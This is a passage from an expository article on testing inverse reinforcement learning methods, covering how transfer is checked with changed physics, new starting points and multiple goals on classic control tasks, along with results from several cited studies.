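| Mountain Car, both versions | Starting range, arrival speed | Gravity, engine power, flag position |
| CartPole | Starting range, choice of reward | Gravity, masses, pole length, force |
| Acrobot | Starting range, choice of two sets of equations | Masses, link lengths, torque |
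| Pendulum | Starting range, gravity | Mass, length, maximum torque |

Mountain Car's `goal_velocity` setting is the minimum speed at which the car must reach the flag, so changing it alters the goal but not the physics. The documentation's example sets it to 0.1, but the car's speed can't exceed 0.07, so a researcher who copied that line would make the task impossible to complete.

Pendulum is the only one of the tasks with a built-in setting for gravity. The Farama Foundation gives 9.81 as an example, which is too close to the default of 10 for a useful transfer test. Below 4, the motor is stronger than gravity at every angle, so the agent can lift the rod directly instead of swinging it. Testing in that range would expose a learned reward that wrongly encoded the swing as the goal.

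For most other changes, researchers have to edit the simulator or use an extension. *CARL* (2021) adds adjustable physics to the classic control tasks. In CartPole, for example, the pole can be from a tenth to ten times its default length. Benjamins and colleagues found that even simple tasks become difficult for standard learning algorithms when the physics vary, so the comparison run that uses the true reward has to use the new physics too.

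### New starting points

The simplest transfer test changes where episodes start. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods do poorly on this test because they raise the reward along the expert's path and lower it elsewhere. An agent that starts far from the path then gets no indication of which way to go.

BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It updates the policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, and traces the error back through the policy update to correct the reward. The policy explores during training, so the reward must also guide it in states the expert never visited.

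They tested this with a point that moves in two dimensions and has five steps to reach a goal at the centre. Four demonstrations approach the goal from different directions. For the transfer test, they trained new policies from starting positions that didn't overlap with the original ones. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode.

| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
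|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, exact | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

Guided cost learning produced a perfect policy, but the reward it learned was useless. AIRL and f-IRL passed the ordinary retraining test but did much worse from the new starting states. The AIRL result is uncertain, however, because its standard error over three runs is 0.78, which is larger than the average.

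AIRL's reward also put the goal in the right place. When Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, its distance fell to 0.08. The reward was highest near the centre but almost flat away from the demonstrated paths, so the solver took longer to find the peak. Mountain Car's true reward is also flat, yet it describes the goal correctly. BC-IRL's advantage therefore comes partly from rewards that are easier to learn from.

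The results on a simulated robot arm are clearer. The arm had to move its hand to a target whose position changed between episodes, and the 100 demonstrations used targets inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. Policies trained on either method's reward succeeded at least 96% of the time within that cube. The hardest test drew targets from a cube with about 21 times the volume. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward reached 76% of these targets, compared with 34% for AIRL's reward. Behaviour cloning, which uses no reward, reached 35%.

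AIRL's reward was still useful under milder changes. In a cube with sides of 0.4 metres, it led to 94% success, while the policy trained alongside it reached only 57%. A paper that tested nothing beyond that cube could have reported that AIRL's rewards generalise well.

### Letting the expert drive under several sets of physics

A single demonstration with the stronger engine would rule out the valley-floor bonus, because the expert would drive straight from −0.5 to the flag without rocking or making a fast pass. The active IRL method of Villin and colleagues uses this idea by letting the learner choose the physics for each new demonstration.

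The method first cycles through the available sets of dynamics until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then identifies features of the reward that are still uncertain and would affect the best policy under some of the dynamics. It takes the next demonstration from the dynamics that reveal most about those features.

Villin and colleagues tested it on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, each with ten sets of dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they trained policies under 1,000 new sets of dynamics and recorded the worst loss of return, which is multiplied by 100 here. The collections of dynamics are either "evenly different", where every set is about equally unlike the others, or "unevenly different", where some sets are similar to each other and others are unlike any of the others.

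| Method | Training dynamics | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | Chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | In turn, then chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL in rotation | All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows matter most for the classic control tasks, where researchers normally use one expert and one set of physics. In that setting, the recovered reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's policy. The usual claim that rewards transfer better than policies held only when the demonstrations came from varied dynamics.

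In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the performance that rotation reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach. A Mountain Car with an engine too weak to climb the hill even by building up momentum might be informative for the same reason.

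These results depend on conditions that a real expert would rarely meet. The method assumes that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The experiments use finite tasks with policies that a computer can calculate exactly. More demonstrations can't remove all the error under new dynamics, because that error may depend on features of the reward that none of the training dynamics reveal.

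### Several goals on one hill

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, trained Mountain Car agents on several goals at once. Given the rewards, they recovered world models, which predict the next state. IRL methods usually use some knowledge of the physics to infer the reward instead.

One agent had four goals spread along the track and received a reward of 1 for coming within 0.1 of the current goal. Another had four goals defined by velocity. For each agent, the researchers searched for the transition rule that would make its estimates of long-run value consistent with the known rewards. The normalised squared error of the recovered physics was 0.0067 for the position agent and 0.0072 for the velocity agent. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the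 learning or extraction method rather than the choice of goals.

The result shows how much physics an agent's values can contain. This matters for IRL because several methods calculate the reward from estimated values, and any physics the calculation doesn't remove ends up in the reward.

The set-up could also improve IRL tests. A researcher could train experts for four goal positions and four goal velocities on the same hill, hide the goals, and check whether a method can tell them apart. Letcher and colleagues also used harder goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed of 0.05. Neither a constant reward nor one based on position alone can express that goal.

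### Small worlds and perfect experts

Even with changed physics, the classic tasks have only two to four state variables, so a grid, a short list of polynomials or a very small network can cover the whole state space. A method that depends on such coverage may fail on a robot with dozens of joints and sensors.

The physics are also almost entirely deterministic. In Mountain Car, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and only the starting position varies. This makes inference easier in some ways, since the proof that AIRL can recover the true reward applies to deterministic dynamics. But it also removes useful evidence, such as how much drivers slow down on an icy road, which shows how much they fear a crash. In a deterministic task, an expert can come very close to failure without risk, so its behaviour reveals little about how bad failure would be.

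Each task has one simple goal, and two also penalize effort. Most human goals involve trade-offs between speed, comfort, safety and expense, but a method can do well on all of these tasks without estimating such a trade-off accurately.

The experts usually come from an algorithm trained on the true reward, as in the tests by Fu and colleagues. Such an expert fits the assumptions of IRL unusually well. A person playing Mountain Car for the first time may accelerate right for 50 steps before discovering that the car has to back up. An IRL method that assumes this person is nearly optimal has to infer from those steps a preference for the right-hand slope. Villin and colleagues prove a bound in which an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to how far it falls short of optimal. This added error is small for an expert with minor lapses but can be large for a beginner.

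Finally, demonstrations cover only a small part of the state space. Standard Mountain Car episodes all start at rest near the bottom, so experts follow much the same spiral through position and velocity. They always pass x = 0.2 at speed, so the reward learned for a car standing still there depends mostly on the function class. A researcher can test that learned reward by changing the starting range. More data also helps. Chen and colleagues found that their method recovered worse rewards when they cut the demonstrations to a half or a quarter.

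### One name, two rankings

Results may not carry over even to another version of the same task. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared the OpenAI Gym version of Hopper, a one-legged robot, with the version in the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of tasks. The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, its reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and its episodes continue for 1,000 steps even if it falls.

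They ran three ordinary (non-inverse) reinforcement learning methods with 30 random seeds. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the physics, did at least as well as SAC, which doesn't. On the DeepMind version, SAC did poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward.

The ending rule explains only part of the reversal. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version, MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same. The remaining differences must come from the robot, the reward or other details of the simulation.

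They also tested DIAYN, which learns varied behaviours without a reward by training a discriminator to tell them apart. Its inventors had reported that it learned dynamic skills in the Gym version. In the DeepMind version, where falling doesn't end the episode, the robot learned to collapse into different poses and stay there, because still poses are easy to tell apart. Adversarial IRL also relies on a discriminator, so whether falling ends the episode could affect what it learns too.

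If the ranking of solvers depends on the version of the task, the ranking of the IRL methods that use those solvers may depend on it too. Outperforming other methods on one version of Mountain Car or CartPole is therefore weak evidence that an IRL method will do so on another version, and even weaker evidence that it will do so on control problems in general.

### What newer papers test on

Recent IRL papers often use larger tasks. Chen and colleagues tested nine methods on four kinds: moving a point through mazes of three sizes (PointMaze), completing four household subtasks with a robot arm (Franka Kitchen), handling a pen with a robot hand (Adroit Pen), and pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T).

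Differences between methods are clearer on these tasks than on CartPole, where many methods reach the maximum score. On Franka Kitchen, the correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.24 to 0.67. AIRL's correlation was 0.65 on the smallest maze and 0.44 in the kitchen. Some of the low values may be due to harmless reward shaping.

Franka Kitchen addresses two of the gaps, because it has many more dimensions and a goal with several parts. PointMaze requires longer routes, but its agent is still a point moving in two dimensions. Neither task tests transfer in this study, because Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the recovered rewards and then evaluated them in the original environment. On Adroit Pen and Push-T, they didn't train new policies and only checked whether each reward could separate good trajectories from bad ones. A reward can pass that check and still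 have a loophole that only an agent trying to maximise it would find.

The MuJoCo robots are currently better for testing changed physics. Besides the Ant with disabled legs, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an Ant with legs twice the normal length. But a harder simulator doesn't make the expert more realistic, and the experts for the Ant tests in Fu and colleagues' paper and in *f-IRL* were again trained agents.

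### The case for small tasks

The best argument for keeping the classic tasks is that failures on them are easier to explain. If a method fails in Franka Kitchen, the cause may be the reward network, the solver, the demonstrations or a bug. On a small task, a researcher can plot the reward, calculate a near-optimal policy and rule out most of these causes. The diagnostic tasks in DERAIL follow the same principle.

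Researchers studying transfer also rely on small tasks. Szot and colleagues used the moving point because they could plot its reward, and the plot showed ridges along the demonstrated paths. Villin and colleagues used finite tasks so that errors in the solver couldn't be confused with errors in the reward.

Experiments on small tasks are also quicker to repeat. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one run of ML-IRL on Franka Kitchen took more than 18 hours, so the five runs they averaged would take almost four days one after another. AVRIL trained on CartPole and Acrobot in minutes. With runs that short, a researcher can test dozens of seeds, several goals and a range of engine strengths.

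This argument supports using small tasks to find faults, and it is stronger when researchers use the computing time they save to vary the conditions. Fixed-length Mountain Car with a stronger engine, unfamiliar starting positions and a second goal would still have only two variables and run quickly on an ordinary computer. It would also detect the valley-floor bonus, which the standard test misses.
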